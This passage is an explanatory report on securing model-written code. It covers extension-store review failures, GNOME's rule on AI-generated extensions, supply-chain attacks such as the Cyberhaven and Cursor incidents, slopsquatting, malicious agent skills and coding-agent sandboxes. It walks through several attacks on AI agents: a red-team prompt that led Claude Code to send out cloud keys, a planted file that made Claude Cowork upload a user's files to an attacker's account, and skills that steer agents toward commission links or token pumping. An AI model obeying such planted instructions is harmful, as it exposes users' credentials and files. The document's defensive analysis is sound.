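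The searches often also carried a unique identifier, which could let an operator build a history of one person's health worries or money problems.

Some of these extensions contained almost nothing to review. Antipov (2026), in *319 расширений Chrome перехватывают ваши поисковые запросы*, describes one called Safe Game Search, which changed the search engine through a standard setting in its manifest. It had no background script or content script and requested no additional permissions. Comparing the permissions it requested with those it needed would reveal no excess, and CoCo would have no data flow to trace. To find the problem, a reviewer would have to install the extension, run a search and watch where it went.

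Even that test might miss the problem. Six identical searches through Predator Search, another of the extensions, led to four different outcomes, including Yahoo, other search pages and an error message. The operator's server chose the destination each time, so a reviewer who searched only once could have seen an ordinary page of Yahoo results. The same server could have sent users to phishing pages, although Tuckner found no evidence that any of the operators had done this.

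Many of the extensions were related. One company ran 111 of them, and one family of 58 had about 4.9 million users. Tuckner connected them through their ads, web domains and partner codes, which Google could also have done. TechRepublic's *105K Chrome Installs Linked to Adware and Fake Google Traffic* (2026) describes another network, whose operators spread 152 wallpaper and new-tab extensions over 38 publisher accounts. That makes duplicates harder to spot, and suspending one account leaves most of the network in place.

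Some of the search hijackers date from 2016, so these failures began long before models could write extensions. But models make it easier to produce many variants of the same extension, and comparing files can fail to match them. Standard file-comparison software found any similarity in only 196 of Chaudhry and colleagues' 586 pairs of versions, largely because tools that compress code had renamed variables and reordered functions. A model can rewrite a program much more thoroughly. Comparing what extensions do, as Moreno and colleagues did, should work better against such rewrites.

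### GNOME's attempts to deal with model-written extensions

GNOME, a desktop environment for Linux, is the clearest example of how model-written code affects human reviewers. Its extensions run inside the program that draws the desktop, so a badly written one can destabilize the whole desktop. GNOME's team manually reviews every extension submitted to its official site.

In December 2025, GNOME reviewer Javad Rahmatzadeh announced a rule against AI-generated extensions. On some days, Rahmatzadeh was spending more than six hours reviewing over 15,000 lines of code, some of it from people who had used AI without understanding the result. A typical example was code that checked whether a standard clean-up function existed, called it inside an error handler and logged any failure. The function always exists, so a single line would have been enough. Developers also copy from each other, which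 spreads bad habits to other extensions.

GNOME's rule "Extensions must not be AI-generated" still allows developers to use AI to learn or to complete code, but they "should be able to justify and explain the code they submit", as quoted in WLUG's *New Rule Forbids GNOME Shell Extensions Made Using AI-Generated Code*. GNOME rejects submissions that show signs of AI generation, such as large amounts of unnecessary code, calls to functions that don't exist, or comments that are prompts for a model.

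AI-generated extensions kept arriving, and in July 2026 Rahmatzadeh published guidance addressed to the models, reasoning that AI companies crawl GNOME's blogs. According to GNOME's *#260 Freezing*, most of the AI-generated extensions in the queue repeated the same bad practices, which slowed reviews for everyone.

It's FOSS's *AI Slop Keeps Flooding GNOME Extensions* summarises the guidance for models that write GNOME extensions. Models should target one GNOME version instead of adding checks for several, remove timers and on-screen elements in the right order when an extension shuts down, and not submit placeholder functions. If an extension is only for personal use, the model should add a comment telling the user not to upload it unless they understand JavaScript and can maintain the code.

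That comment protects the reviewers but does little for the user. Someone who follows it keeps code they don't understand on their own machine, where it runs inside the desktop without review. This leaves the least experienced users with the least checking, though it is a reasonable choice for unpaid volunteers.

The guidance seems to have worked in one respect. In *Call for Volunteers to Help GNOME Extensions Team*, published that October, Rahmatzadeh (2026) reports that most of the listed problems disappeared from submissions within weeks. Rahmatzadeh gives no counts, and newer models might have improved without the guidance. But models that can search the web could have found the advice that quickly, and people could have pasted it into their prompts.

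The number of extensions submitted to GNOME had "exploded" since early 2025, most of them were AI-generated, and Rahmatzadeh, a reviewer, was close to burnout. The code was still needlessly complex and took longer to review than code written by people. GNOME had introduced a tool called Shexli that checks submissions for known problems, but someone had to correct its mistakes.

The guidance also makes the December rule harder to enforce. Under the rule, reviewers identify AI-generated code mainly by its faults, and the guidance helps models avoid some of them. Rahmatzadeh had already told a reader who asked for labels on AI-assisted extensions that reviewers would not easily be able to detect such code in future.

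### Delays in the App Store and the rule on downloaded code

Apple has faced a similar increase on a much larger scale. The number of new apps in its App Store rose 84% in early 2026. Some developers have complained of long delays, but Apple says it reviews 90% of submissions within 48 hours.

Apple's figure and the reports of long waits can both be true. If 90% of submissions are reviewed within two days, 10,000 of every 100,000 still take longer, and the figure sets no upper limit on their wait. If total submissions grow and the percentage stays the same, more developers will have long waits. A single figure could also hide slower reviews of new apps if most submissions are updates. To settle the question, Apple would have to publish separate waiting times for new apps and updates, including the slowest cases.

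Review speed is also not a measure of thoroughness. When submissions increase, either waits get longer or the store must add reviewers, automate more or spend less time on each app.

Apple's guideline 2.5.2 forbids apps from downloading or running code that adds or changes features. Without it, a developer could submit a harmless calculator, wait for approval and then have the app download different code. Manifest V3's ban on downloaded code serves the same purpose.

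The rule causes problems for apps that write software at the user's request. Suppose a phone app lets people describe a small tool, such as a price converter, and then generates and runs it. Apple's reviewers can examine the app but not the converter, which does not exist until after they have approved the app. To the reviewers, this is the same as the calculator that changes after approval, even though the user asked for the change. Apple makes a limited exception for apps that teach programming, provided that the user can view and edit all of the code, including code that Apple could not inspect.

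### Banning generated code, questioning authors or testing behaviour

Flathub, an app store for Linux, banned AI-coded submissions in June 2026, and *Flathub's AI slop ban looks like it was the right call* (Sneddon, 2026) defended the decision a month later. A ban saves reviewers time because they can reject obvious cases without diagnosing every fault. But it depends on recognising generated code, so it mostly catches careless people. A competent attacker can tidy up the code, and a developer who admits to using a model is worse off than one who keeps quiet. A ban also would not have stopped the malware that stayed on Edge or the search hijackers, which the stores could have rejected for their behaviour.

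GNOME's requirement that developers be able to explain their code is a better test because it checks whether anyone will be able to fix the extension when it breaks, which matters more than who typed it. But a model can write the explanation too. One reply Rahmatzadeh received still included the model's advice to the submitter on how to answer the reviewer. A small change made during a live call would be harder to fake, but GNOME's volunteers don't have time for such calls. Requiring one would also shut out people who can't program but whose extensions work well.

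Testing what an extension does, regardless of who or what wrote it, would address more of the measured failures. A reviewer who watched the network traffic could have seen the screen recorder sending out Facebook cookies or Safe Game Search redirecting a query. Software can do much of this testing. Microsoft is already adding AI and automated checks to its review of Edge extensions in response to AI-coded submissions, according to TechSpot's *Microsoft is using AI to review the flood of AI-coded Edge extensions*.

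Behavioural tests can also miss malicious extensions that wait for a set time or a server signal before doing anything harmful, so stores would have to repeat the tests after publication. The tests can't show that the code is easy to maintain, or that it will handle situations the testers didn't try.

The best way to review extensions depends on the store. The Chrome Web Store has nearly 200,000 extensions, too many for Google to question every author, and its worst measured failures involve behaviour that Google had already seen and banned. Repeated behavioural tests and a list of removals shared across stores would probably help most there. GNOME receives fewer submissions, and a single bad extension can destabilise the whole desktop, so it has more reason to insist that authors understand their code.

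## Supply-chain compromise when a model writes the code

Some people have a model write their browser extensions instead of installing them from a store. Pieter Levels, a developer who posts as levelsio, argues for this in *I open sourced my first Chrome extension SuperLevels*. He writes that spyware and malware companies are increasingly buying extensions, which can then steal login cookies, empty cryptocurrency wallets or sell browsing histories. He replaced all his extensions with a single one written by a model, which he trusts "because I made it" and because he can read its source code.

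Levels worries about supply-chain compromise, an attack that reaches users through something they already trust, such as an update, a publisher's account or a software library. With a self-made extension, he no longer has to trust a publisher, but he does have to trust the tool that writes the code, any libraries the model chooses and any add-ons the tool uses. He also has to fix the extension himself.

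### Hijacked publishers and updates

The danger Levels describes is real. In December 2024, an attacker took over the Chrome extension of Cyberhaven, a company that helps employers stop data leaks. Cyberhaven (2024) described the attack in a preliminary analysis:

1. The attacker sent a phishing email to the extension's public support address.
2. An employee clicked the link and reached a genuine Google page, which asked for permission on behalf of an app called "Privacy Policy Extension". The employee approved it.
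3. That approval let the attacker upload a new version of the extension to Google's store. The attacker didn't need the employee's password, and Google didn't ask for a second login factor, although the account had one.
4. The new version was a copy of the clean extension with malicious code added. It passed Google's review.
5. Browsers installed it automatically. When a user visited Facebook, it sent the user's cookies, access token and advertising account details to the attacker.

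*Cyberhaven's Chrome extension security incident and what we're doing about it* (Ting, 2024) reports that malicious code in the extension was active for about 25 hours over Christmas. Cyberhaven removed the malicious version from the store within an hour of noticing it, and automatic updates then delivered a clean version.

Cyberhaven was one of many targets. SiliconANGLE's *Hackers compromise Chrome extensions with 400,000+ users* (2024) was an early report, and the total grew as investigators found more cases. Cyberhaven's *Final analysis* (2025) counts more than 30 other extensions, with over 2.6 million users, that the same campaign may have compromised.

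A private extension that its owner loads from a folder is safe from this kind of attack. It has no publisher account to phish and no company to buy, and Chrome doesn't fetch updates for it. Its code changes only when a person or program on the machine changes the files.

Levels has also published SuperLevels for others, and his argument is weaker for them because they have to trust his code and his GitHub account. A copy in a folder doesn't update itself, so an attacker who took over the account would reach only people who downloaded the extension afterwards. Levels suggests having an AI model audit the code before installing it, which is sensible, though model reviewers miss some flaws.

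### When the coding tool is compromised

Attackers can also compromise the tool that writes the code. Cursor, an AI code editor, has its own marketplace for VS Code extensions. According to Cursor's *Security notice*, the marketplace offered a tampered copy of the extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, between about 2:27 a.m. and 1:35 p.m. Pacific time on October 29, 2026.

Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published two weeks later, traces the attack back to one of its suppliers:

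1. Cursor had given Fireworks, which trained and ran AI models for it, a key to stored records of coding-agent sessions. Fireworks exposed the key, and an attacker used it to copy the records.
2. A few of the records contained passwords or access keys that nobody had removed. The attacker used these to get into some of Cursor's internal tools and found more credentials there.
3. With one of the stolen credentials, the attacker put altered copies of the Claude Code extension on the cache that supplies Cursor's marketplace.

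Open VSX, the public registry that supplies Cursor's marketplace, had only the clean version throughout. The attacker did not need Anthropic's publisher account, so a user who checked the publisher's name would have seen nothing wrong.

The altered extension tried to give the attacker permanent access to the machine. It added the attacker's key to the list accepted for remote login, tried to switch on the remote login service, and set up scripts to keep a connection open. Switching on the service requires administrator rights, so this step failed on most Macs and Windows machines. The extension still sent the attacker details of the machine, and its scripts could keep running after the user uninstalled it.

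Cursor says at most 5,000 users could have received a tampered copy. Some may have done nothing to install it. The Hacker News' *Official Claude Code Extension on Cursor Marketplace Trojanized with Persistent SSH Backdoor* (2026) quotes a researcher who says automatic updates could have delivered it.

Neither company's account mentions changes to the code the agent wrote for users. But an attacker who could log in to the machine could also edit a private extension's files, and Chrome would run the edited version the next time it loaded the extension.

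The malicious Cyberhaven code ran inside the browser, while an editor extension has all of the user's rights. Someone who installs a coding agent to avoid store extensions may therefore give its publisher more access than the extension publishers had.

The stolen session records are a less obvious risk, because a user fixing a private extension might paste a login cookie or an access key into the conversation, and a supplier could store a copy for months. The attacker obtained session records from fewer than 0.05% of people who had not turned on Cursor's Privacy Mode, but credentials from a few sessions were enough to start the attack on the marketplace.

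### Packages that do not exist

Programs often use packages, which are libraries that other people publish in public registries. The main registries are PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Models sometimes name a package that doesn't exist, and attackers can take advantage of this in what researchers call "slopsquatting":

1. The attacker asks models many programming questions and collects the invented package names.
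2. The attacker registers a malicious package under one of the names. Registration is free, and neither registry reviews first-time uploads.
3. A user asks a model for a similar program, and the model suggests the same name.
4. The user or a coding agent installs the package, and the attacker's code runs with the user's rights.

If nobody has registered the name, the installation fails, and the user or agent can look for the right package. Once an attacker registers it, the installation works and they see no error.

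In a 2024 study, Spracklen and colleagues found that 5.2% of the packages commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave five newer models the same set of about 40,000 programming questions. In November 2026, Churilov checked the package names against the live registries, using two methods for each registry and repeating the checks on a second day.

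| Model | Invented share of all packages named | Python answers with an invented name | JavaScript answers with an invented name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 4.2% | 0.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% | 5.1% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% | 5.9% | 1.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.8% | 4.7% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0% | 3.9% | 0.6% |

These rates are similar to those of the best commercial models in 2024, and DeepSeek's open model has caught up with the commercial ones. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper gave higher rates, partly because they counted some correct code as wrong. GPT-5.4-mini's rates per answer look better than they should, because it gave no usable code for almost a third of the prompts. Churilov collected the answers in April 2026, and all five models have successors, which may do better.

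For someone making a personal tool, the programming language matters more than which of these models they use. About 1 in 20 Python answers contained an invented package name, compared with about 1 in 100 JavaScript answers. Browser extensions use JavaScript, and many small ones need no packages. A script that sorts photographs is more likely to be in Python.

All five models invented the same 104 package names, so a malicious package published under one of those names could reach users of several companies' models. Registries can block some of these names, and one organisation already controls who can publish under four of them.

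So far, attackers don't seem to be registering many of the names. Of the 2,282 invented names in the study, someone registered 25 (1.1%) within about six months, and at least one of the 25 packages contained malware. Churilov accidentally published the list of shared names during that time, which provided a test of whether publicity attracts attackers. People were no more likely to register the published names than the others, but the test could have detected only a large effect, such as a rise from 1% to about 10%.

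A rough calculation gives a sense of the risk. On average, 4.7% of Python answers contained an invented name. If people registered common and rare names equally often, about

4.7% × 1.1% = 0.05%

of Python answers, or one in 2,000, would have named a package that someone registered during those six months. Most of those packages may be harmless, since Churilov did not inspect their contents and researchers also reserve names to protect users.

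But this calculation leaves out packages that already existed when the model named them. At least 23 of the names that models suggested had belonged to malware that the registries later removed. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) tested small models that run on a user's own machine and found that half of the names they invented already existed on PyPI, as low-quality packages or lookalikes of real ones. The user therefore has to check that a package is the right one as well as that it exists, for example by following a link from the project's official website.

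Models invent fewer packages when they look packages up before answering, but they still invent some. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), retrieval reduced the average share of invented Python packages across eight models from 24.7% to 11.5%. Some of the models had under two billion parameters, which partly explains why these rates are much higher than Churilov's. Once an attacker has registered an invented name, a lookup may also make the malicious package seem legitimate.

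An attacker can also phish the publisher of a real package, just as one phished Cyberhaven's employee. A private extension with six packages depends on at least six publishers, and that number can grow without the owner noticing. When Andročec added security requirements to a prompt, the agents declared roughly twice as many packages.

### Malicious agent skills

An agent skill runs with the agent's rights, so someone who uses a stranger's skill to write a private extension has to trust that stranger as well.

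Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, looked for malicious skills among 98,380 that two public indexes listed in January 2026. Pattern matching and an AI model picked out 4,287 suspicious ones. The researchers ran each one in an isolated environment containing fake passwords and keys, to see whether it tried to steal them. The runs raised alarms for 762 skills, which two researchers examined by hand. They confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the total, and the indexes removed them all.

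One skill, called "math-calculator", gave an attacker control of the user's machine. Another sent the attacker a hidden copy of every email. 84% of the malicious or dangerous elements were in the skills' main instruction files, not in their scripts, so a user who checks only the code would miss most of them.

The true number of malicious skills is probably higher. The researchers rechecked a tenth of the suspicious skills that they had not confirmed and found that 1.9% were attacks they had missed. At that rate, they missed about 80 in all, which would raise the total to about 235. A further 93% of the rechecked skills contained triggers that hadn't fired during the 60-second runs, and it is unclear how many of those were malicious.

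The rate on ClawHub, the marketplace for the AI agent OpenClaw, was far higher. In February 2026, the security company Koi reported that 341 of ClawHub's 2,857 skills (12%) were malicious. Most included instructions to install a "prerequisite" that stole passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. By the middle of the month, Koi had found 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700.

One campaign published 335 of the original 341 malicious skills on ClawHub, which mostly explains the high rate there. Without those 335, six of the remaining 2,522 skills were malicious (0.24%), close to the rate that Liu, Chen and colleagues found. A single attacker can greatly change the percentage by uploading hundreds of copies. A user's chance of installing malware also depends on which skills they choose, so neither percentage measures it.

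ClawHub responded by scanning skills with VirusTotal and a tool called ClawScan. Unit 42 still found five malicious skills that the marketplace had not blocked between February and May 2026. Two used much the same fake prerequisite as the earlier campaign. Another hid its malicious command at the start of a file with 22 MB of padding, because many scanners skip very large files.

The other two misused the agent itself. A skill that offered financial advice instructed the agent to fetch recommendations from the publisher's server and always use links that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the recommendations without updating the skill. The last skill had agents pool their users' cryptocurrency to inflate the price of a token. ClawHub deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them.

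Combining scanners helps because they detect different things. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera et al., 2026) examined 67,453 skills, 206 of which had a malicious verdict. VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206, while SkillSpector, which checks for risky agent behaviour, flagged 14. A clean result still leaves considerable doubt, since individual scanners in *After the Party* (2026) caught between 22% and 61% of the skills they should have flagged.

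A malicious skill could also affect an extension that the user thinks of as their own. If the skill's instructions led the agent to add a line that sends cookies to an outside server, that line would end up in the user's folder with the rest of the code. The user could avoid this risk by not installing skills from strangers, and a small extension rarely needs one.

### Repairs to private code

Cyberhaven's customers received both the malicious version and the clean one through automatic updates. A private extension doesn't receive malicious updates or automatic fixes. If someone discovers a flaw in a library it uses, or in a pattern the model often writes, the extension stays vulnerable until its owner asks for a fix. The owner may not hear about the flaw, because nobody else knows the extension exists.

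The loss may be small, since most extensions in Chrome's store had never received an update when Hsu and colleagues checked. Private code also gives attackers less reason to look for flaws, because a flaw in a private extension usually exposes a single user whose code the attacker hasn't seen, while one in a popular extension exposes many people. This protection is weaker if the owner publishes the code, or if models tend to write the same flaw for everyone who makes a similar request.

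Owners can ask a model to review the extension every few months, and use a package manager's audit command to check the extension's libraries against lists of known vulnerabilities. They should also ask for a list of the model's changes and read it, because a model that fixes one library may add another or request a new permission. Owners should delete tools they no longer use.

### What the main defences stop

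Developers have several ways to protect themselves against compromised software, and most of them also work for a personal tool.

| Defence | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned versions | Automatic installation of a later, malicious version | Malware already in the chosen version |
| Delayed updates | Malicious versions that someone discovers during the delay | Malware that stays hidden for longer |
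| Signed builds | Copies that an attacker altered after the publisher signed them | A dishonest publisher or a stolen signing key |
| Few dependencies | Attacks through packages the program no longer uses | A compromised coding tool |

Pinning a package means recording the exact version a program should use, so that a newer one doesn't replace it automatically. The record should include a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file's contents. The tampered Claude Code extension carried the version number 2.1.313, so pinning that number alone would not have blocked it, but including the clean file's hash would have.

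Comparing files with the hashes of known malware is less reliable. Cursor's first notice listed only version 2.1.313. Its revised notice, published in Japanese as *セキュリティに関するお知らせ*, adds version 2.1.312. It also assigns to 2.1.312 a Windows hash that the first notice gave for 2.1.313. Someone who relied on the first list could have missed a tampered file.

The owner of a small extension can pin a library by copying its file into the extension's folder. But pinned code doesn't get fixes until the owner updates it.

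Users who waited two days before installing updates would have avoided both the malicious Cyberhaven version, which was active for about 25 hours, and the tampered Claude Code extension, which was available for about 11. A delay works only if other people install the update first and notice the problem, and it would have done little against the malware that stayed in Edge's store for more than a year. It also postpones urgent fixes, so those should be exempt.

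A publisher signs a build with a secret key, and the user's software checks the signature with a matching public key. If someone alters the build afterwards, the check fails. If Cursor's editor had required a valid signature from Anthropic, it would have rejected the altered copies. The attacker didn't get the keys Cursor uses to sign its releases, and Cursor says its app and official updates were unaffected.

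In January 2025, Cyberhaven complained that Google's store did not let it sign its extension. Cyberhaven's signing keys were safe during the attack, so requiring its signature on every update would probably have stopped the malicious version. The company planned to host the extension itself, use its own software to check the extension for tampering, and let customers control when they received updates.

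A signature proves who approved a program, but the program can still be harmful. If a developer sells an extension and hands over the signing key, the new owner's spyware will have a valid signature. Signing therefore doesn't address the sales Levels worries about.

Using fewer packages reduces the number of publishers a program's owner has to trust. The owner can ask the model to use only the browser's built-in functions and to justify any package it adds. This is probably the best defence for most personal extensions, because it also protects against package names the model invents and reduces the need for repairs. However, a model that writes its own encryption to avoid using a package may introduce worse flaws than the package would have.

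### When a self-made extension is safer

Levels's argument works best for small tools that need few permissions and no packages. A dark mode switch or a button that formats data can work for years with little maintenance, and a private version removes the risk that someone will buy or hijack it. The argument is weak for password managers and ad blockers, because these need specialists to keep up with new attacks or website changes.

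Combining tools in one extension increases the damage a single flaw can do. SuperLevels has 14 features, including a cookie editor and several tools that change web pages. It replaces extensions from several publishers, but the parts of an extension's background script share the same permissions, so a flaw in a minor feature could expose the user's cookies. Separate extensions with narrower permissions would limit the damage. A self-made extension can also depend on outside companies. The music recogniser in SuperLevels sends ten seconds of audio to ACRCloud, which the user has to trust regardless of who wrote the extension.

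If the person already uses a coding agent, having it write one more small extension adds little to what they have to trust, and may let them stop trusting the publisher of the extension it replaces. If they don't, installing an agent to replace a single extension could leave them worse off, because the agent normally gets more access than the extension had. They could instead ask a model for the code in a chat window and save the files themselves, which doesn't give the model access to the machine.

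## Sandboxes and other limits on running code

When model-written code runs, a flaw that every reviewer missed can let it do anything the program's privileges allow. A sandbox reduces those privileges by limiting, from outside the program, the files, network and system functions it can reach. Unlike the eBPF verifier, which checks a program before it runs, a sandbox limits the program while it runs, so it works even on code that nobody has read.

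### How a sandbox works

Programs can't open files or network connections on their own. They have to ask the operating system, which can refuse. Suppose a coding agent writes a script that sorts photographs, and runs it under the rule that it may change files only in the Pictures folder and may not use the network:

1. The agent asks the operating system to start the script with this rule attached.
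2. The script asks to move a photo into a subfolder of Pictures. The operating system checks the rule and moves the photo.
3. Because of a mistake in the code, the script asks to delete a file in Documents. The operating system refuses and returns an error.
4. The script starts a second program to delete the file. That program inherits the rule and gets the same error.

According to Wiesen in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, every command that OpenAI's Codex runs starts inside a sandbox, and so does everything the command launches.

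The script must also be unable to change the rule. If the rule were in a settings file inside Pictures, the script could edit it. Codex therefore stops sandboxed commands from writing to its settings folder in a project, though they can change most other files there. The four agents that Pirch and colleagues tested had no such separation.

Instructions to a model can't replace a sandbox, because the model may not comply. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise in February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt. The prompt included routine set-up steps and an instruction to read the employee's cloud access keys and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The instruction came from the user, so the model's safeguards had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concluded that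 only limits on files and network connections would reliably have stopped the attack.

### Four levels of isolation

| Kind of sandbox | What separates the code from the machine | Main cost | Example on personal computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language runtime | The program that executes the script checks its requests | Someone has to list the permissions | Scripts run with Deno |
| Operating-system rules | The operating system checks requests | Some tools stop working | Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, Zed |
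| Container | The code sees its own set of files and programs | Someone has to build it and choose what to share | Development containers in VS Code |
| Virtual machine | The code has its own operating system | Start-up time, memory and a second system to maintain | Claude Cowork |

Deno, a runtime (a program that executes code) for JavaScript, gives a script no access to the user's files or the network unless the user grants it with a flag such as "--allow-read=Pictures". The more widely used Node.js has a similar feature, but it is off by default and its developers don't intend it to contain malicious code. Such permissions slow a script down very little. Their main weakness is that they apply only to code the runtime itself executes. If the user lets a Deno script start other programs, those programs run with all of the user's rights.

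Most coding agents use operating-system rules because these also cover those other programs. macOS has a built-in system called Seatbelt, and agents on Linux often use a tool called bubblewrap. According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, commands in Claude Code's sandbox can by default change files only in the current folder and its subfolders, and the user has to approve each new internet domain. Codex has no internet access by default. The code editors Zed and Cursor apply similar limits to their agents.

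The default limits on reading are much looser. Sandboxed commands in Claude Code and Codex can read most files on the computer, so the photo script could open the user's tax returns and login keys. It couldn't send them anywhere unless the user had allowed a destination. Users of Claude Code can block reading of the whole home folder and then allow only the current project, which is safer for a script that doesn't need other files. Anthropic warns that file and network limits depend on each other, because a program without network limits can send out the files it reads, and a program without file limits can alter the system to give itself network access.

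Anthropic says the sandbox slows commands down only slightly. Upkeep is the bigger drawback, because some tools don't work inside the sandbox and others need permission to reach particular sites or folders. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance".

Windows has been harder to support. Wiesen considered three of its existing features for Codex:

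- **AppContainer** suits apps that know in advance what they need, but a coding agent may run almost any tool a developer has installed.
- **Windows Sandbox** opens a separate, disposable desktop. It can't work directly on the user's own files and tools, and the Home edition of Windows doesn't include it.
- **Integrity levels** would have let Codex write to the project folder only by opening the folder to every other low-trust program on the machine.

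OpenAI built its own sandbox instead. The first version needed no administrator rights, but it could only discourage network use by pointing common tools at a dead address. Any program that ignored those settings could still connect. The current version runs commands under separate Windows accounts and uses the Windows firewall to block one of the accounts from the internet. Setting this up requires administrator rights, so the user has to approve an elevated installer once. The agent's later commands then have fewer rights, which is a reasonable trade if the installer comes from OpenAI.

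A container gives code its own files and its own list of running programs, but it shares the core of the operating system with the machine. The photo script could read the Pictures folder only if the user had shared it, and it couldn't read the login keys because they wouldn't exist inside the container. Anthropic publishes an example container that holds the entire Claude Code agent and has a firewall that blocks connections to unapproved destinations. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only the commands the agent runs, while its file-editing tools and many add-ons run outside the sandbox under separate permissions.

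A virtual machine has its own operating system kernel, so code that takes over that kernel still has to get past the software that runs the virtual machine. Anthropic chose this design for Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, because its users are less likely to understand shell commands and so can't be expected to judge them. Code in the virtual machine can reach folders the user has shared but not the rest of the disk, and the user's stored passwords stay outside the virtual machine.

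In the first version, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so a failure at start-up made Cowork unusable. Anthropic moved the part that handles the conversation with the user and chooses actions onto the computer itself, and left only code execution inside the virtual machine. This is more reliable, but Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview* notes that the agent's own file access now depends on permission checks in the app. The isolation also prevents security software on the computer from monitoring what happens inside the virtual machine.

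Some tools have moved towards stronger isolation. Docker's *A New Approach for Coding Agent Safety* (2025) proposed running local agents in containers, but Docker's free sandbox product now gives an agent a small virtual machine.

### How far sandboxes reduce permission prompts

Claude Code originally asked the user to approve every shell command, file change and network connection. Anthropic reports that adding an operating-system sandbox cut these prompts by 84%, which would reduce 50 prompts a day to eight.

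The figure measures interruptions, not how much harm the sandbox prevented. Much of the reduction follows from the design, since one of the sandbox's two modes runs commands without asking the user if they stay inside the boundary. The figure is also an average from one company's product. A person whose work needs many websites or tools that don't work in the sandbox would see a smaller reduction.

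The remaining prompts matter more because approving one often lets a command run outside the sandbox. When a command fails inside Claude Code's sandbox, the agent may prompt the user for permission to rerun it outside, without the sandbox's limits on files and network. Users can turn this option off, but some commands then won't work at all.

Sandboxing an agent also doesn't restrict the code it writes once that code runs outside the sandbox. Claude Code could write the currency extension inside a strict sandbox, with no access to the internet or the user's other files. Once the user loads the finished folder into Chrome, the extension runs in the browser with whatever permissions its manifest requests. A script that the user later runs from an ordinary terminal is also outside the sandbox. Zed blocks its agent from writing to a project's ".git" folder because scripts stored there can run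 automatically outside the sandbox.

### The browser's limits on extensions

Chrome also prevents an extension from starting other programs on the computer, except those the user has separately installed to work with it. Within the browser, Chrome treats a content script's web requests as coming from the page it runs in, according to Chrome for Developers' *Cross-origin network requests*. If the currency extension's content script requests a page from the user's bank, Chrome restricts the request as if the shop's page had made it, so the script normally can't read the reply. The background script can read it if the manifest grants access to the bank's site, so a manifest that covers more sites weakens this protection.

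Manifest V3 also bans extensions from running code downloaded after installation. The ban covers JavaScript and WebAssembly, a compact format for compiled programs, but not data or style sheets, according to Chrome for Developers' *Deal with remote hosted code violations*. The page summariser may therefore download an updated list of sites to ignore, but not a new function for reading pages.

Chrome blocks some ways of breaking this rule, such as running text as code. But the full ban is a store policy, which reviewers enforce by inspecting submitted extensions. They reject an extension even if the forbidden code is in an outside library or never runs. An unpacked extension avoids this inspection, so its owner relies on the browser's blocks.

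Google allows a few exceptions, two of which are useful for model-written code. One is for user-script managers such as Tampermonkey, which run small scripts that the user supplies. A user can ask a model for a script that hides adverts on one site, switch on developer mode, and paste the script into the manager. The store has reviewed the manager but not the script, so unread code can reach web pages this way too.

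The other useful exception is the sandboxed frame, a part of a page where an extension can run newly generated code without giving it the extension's own permissions. An extension that writes small tools on request could run a generated price converter there. The converter would receive the prices the extension passed to it but couldn't read the user's cookies or other tabs. This is better than adding generated code to the background script, where it would have every permission in the manifest.

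### Why editor plug-ins mostly lack such limits

Microsoft has restricted parts of VS Code through a project, begun in early 2020, to sandbox the processes behind the editor's windows (Pasero, 2022, *Migrating VS Code to Process Sandboxing*). The process that runs extensions still has all of the editor's permissions, so an extension can do more on the machine than the code that draws the editor's windows.

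The main reason is probably the work extensions do. A plug-in for a programming language may have to start a compiler, a debugger and a test program, all of which vary from one machine to another. Wiesen rejected AppContainer for much the same reason. A manifest for such a plug-in would need permission to start other programs, and on most computers those programs would have all the user's rights, so the list of permissions would limit very little despite looking precise.

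Simple plug-ins, such as a colour theme or a tool that tidies text, don't need direct access to files or other programs. VS Code's *Extension Host* describes a second way to run extensions, inside a browser-style worker that has no such access. The web version of VS Code runs extensions only this way. Simple plug-ins could work under the same limits on the desktop, but developers have little reason to restrict their own extensions when users don't see a list of permissions.

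Users can limit what extensions can access by opening a project in a container. VS Code can then run many of its extensions there, where they can access only the files the user has shared, although extensions that change the editor's interface still run directly on the user's computer. The sandboxes of coding agents don't restrict extensions. Zed states that its sandbox covers only its own agent, not extensions, ordinary terminal tabs or other companies' agents.

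### What the page summariser can still leak

Even a perfect sandbox has to permit whatever the task requires. The page summariser must read the page and contact a server. The narrower of its two possible manifests lets it read only a page on which the user has clicked, and a rule outside the extension could restrict it to contacting only the summarising service. With both limits in place, the extension can still send that service the text of a private email, because it has to send page text to get a summary. A rule about which connections a program may open doesn't take into account whether the user wanted that particular page sent.

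A list of permitted destinations, or allow-list, still greatly limits where malicious or hijacked code can send the email, which could otherwise go to any server in the world. The attacker has to find a way to receive the data through the summarising service, though that may be easy if the service lets anyone open an account.

Anthropic learned this from a flaw that an outside party reported in Claude Cowork. The agent's allow-list included Anthropic's own service, which the agent needs in order to work. The attack went as follows:

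1. The attacker placed a file with hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account in the user's shared folder.
2. Claude read the file and followed the instructions.
3. It read other files in the folder and uploaded them to Anthropic's service with the attacker's key.
4. The software that enforced the allow-list saw an approved address and let the upload through.

The files arrived in the attacker's account even though no part of the sandbox had broken. Anthropic now thinks of each allow-list entry as a "capability grant", because it permits everything anyone can do through that address. The company fixed the flaw by inspecting requests to its service and allowing only those that carry the current session's credentials.

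The same measures would have these effects on the summariser:

| What the code or the service does | No allow-list | Only the service's address allowed | Address and user's account checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends the page to an unrelated server | Possible | Blocked | Blocked |
| Sends the page to a stranger's account at the service | Possible | Possible | Blocked |
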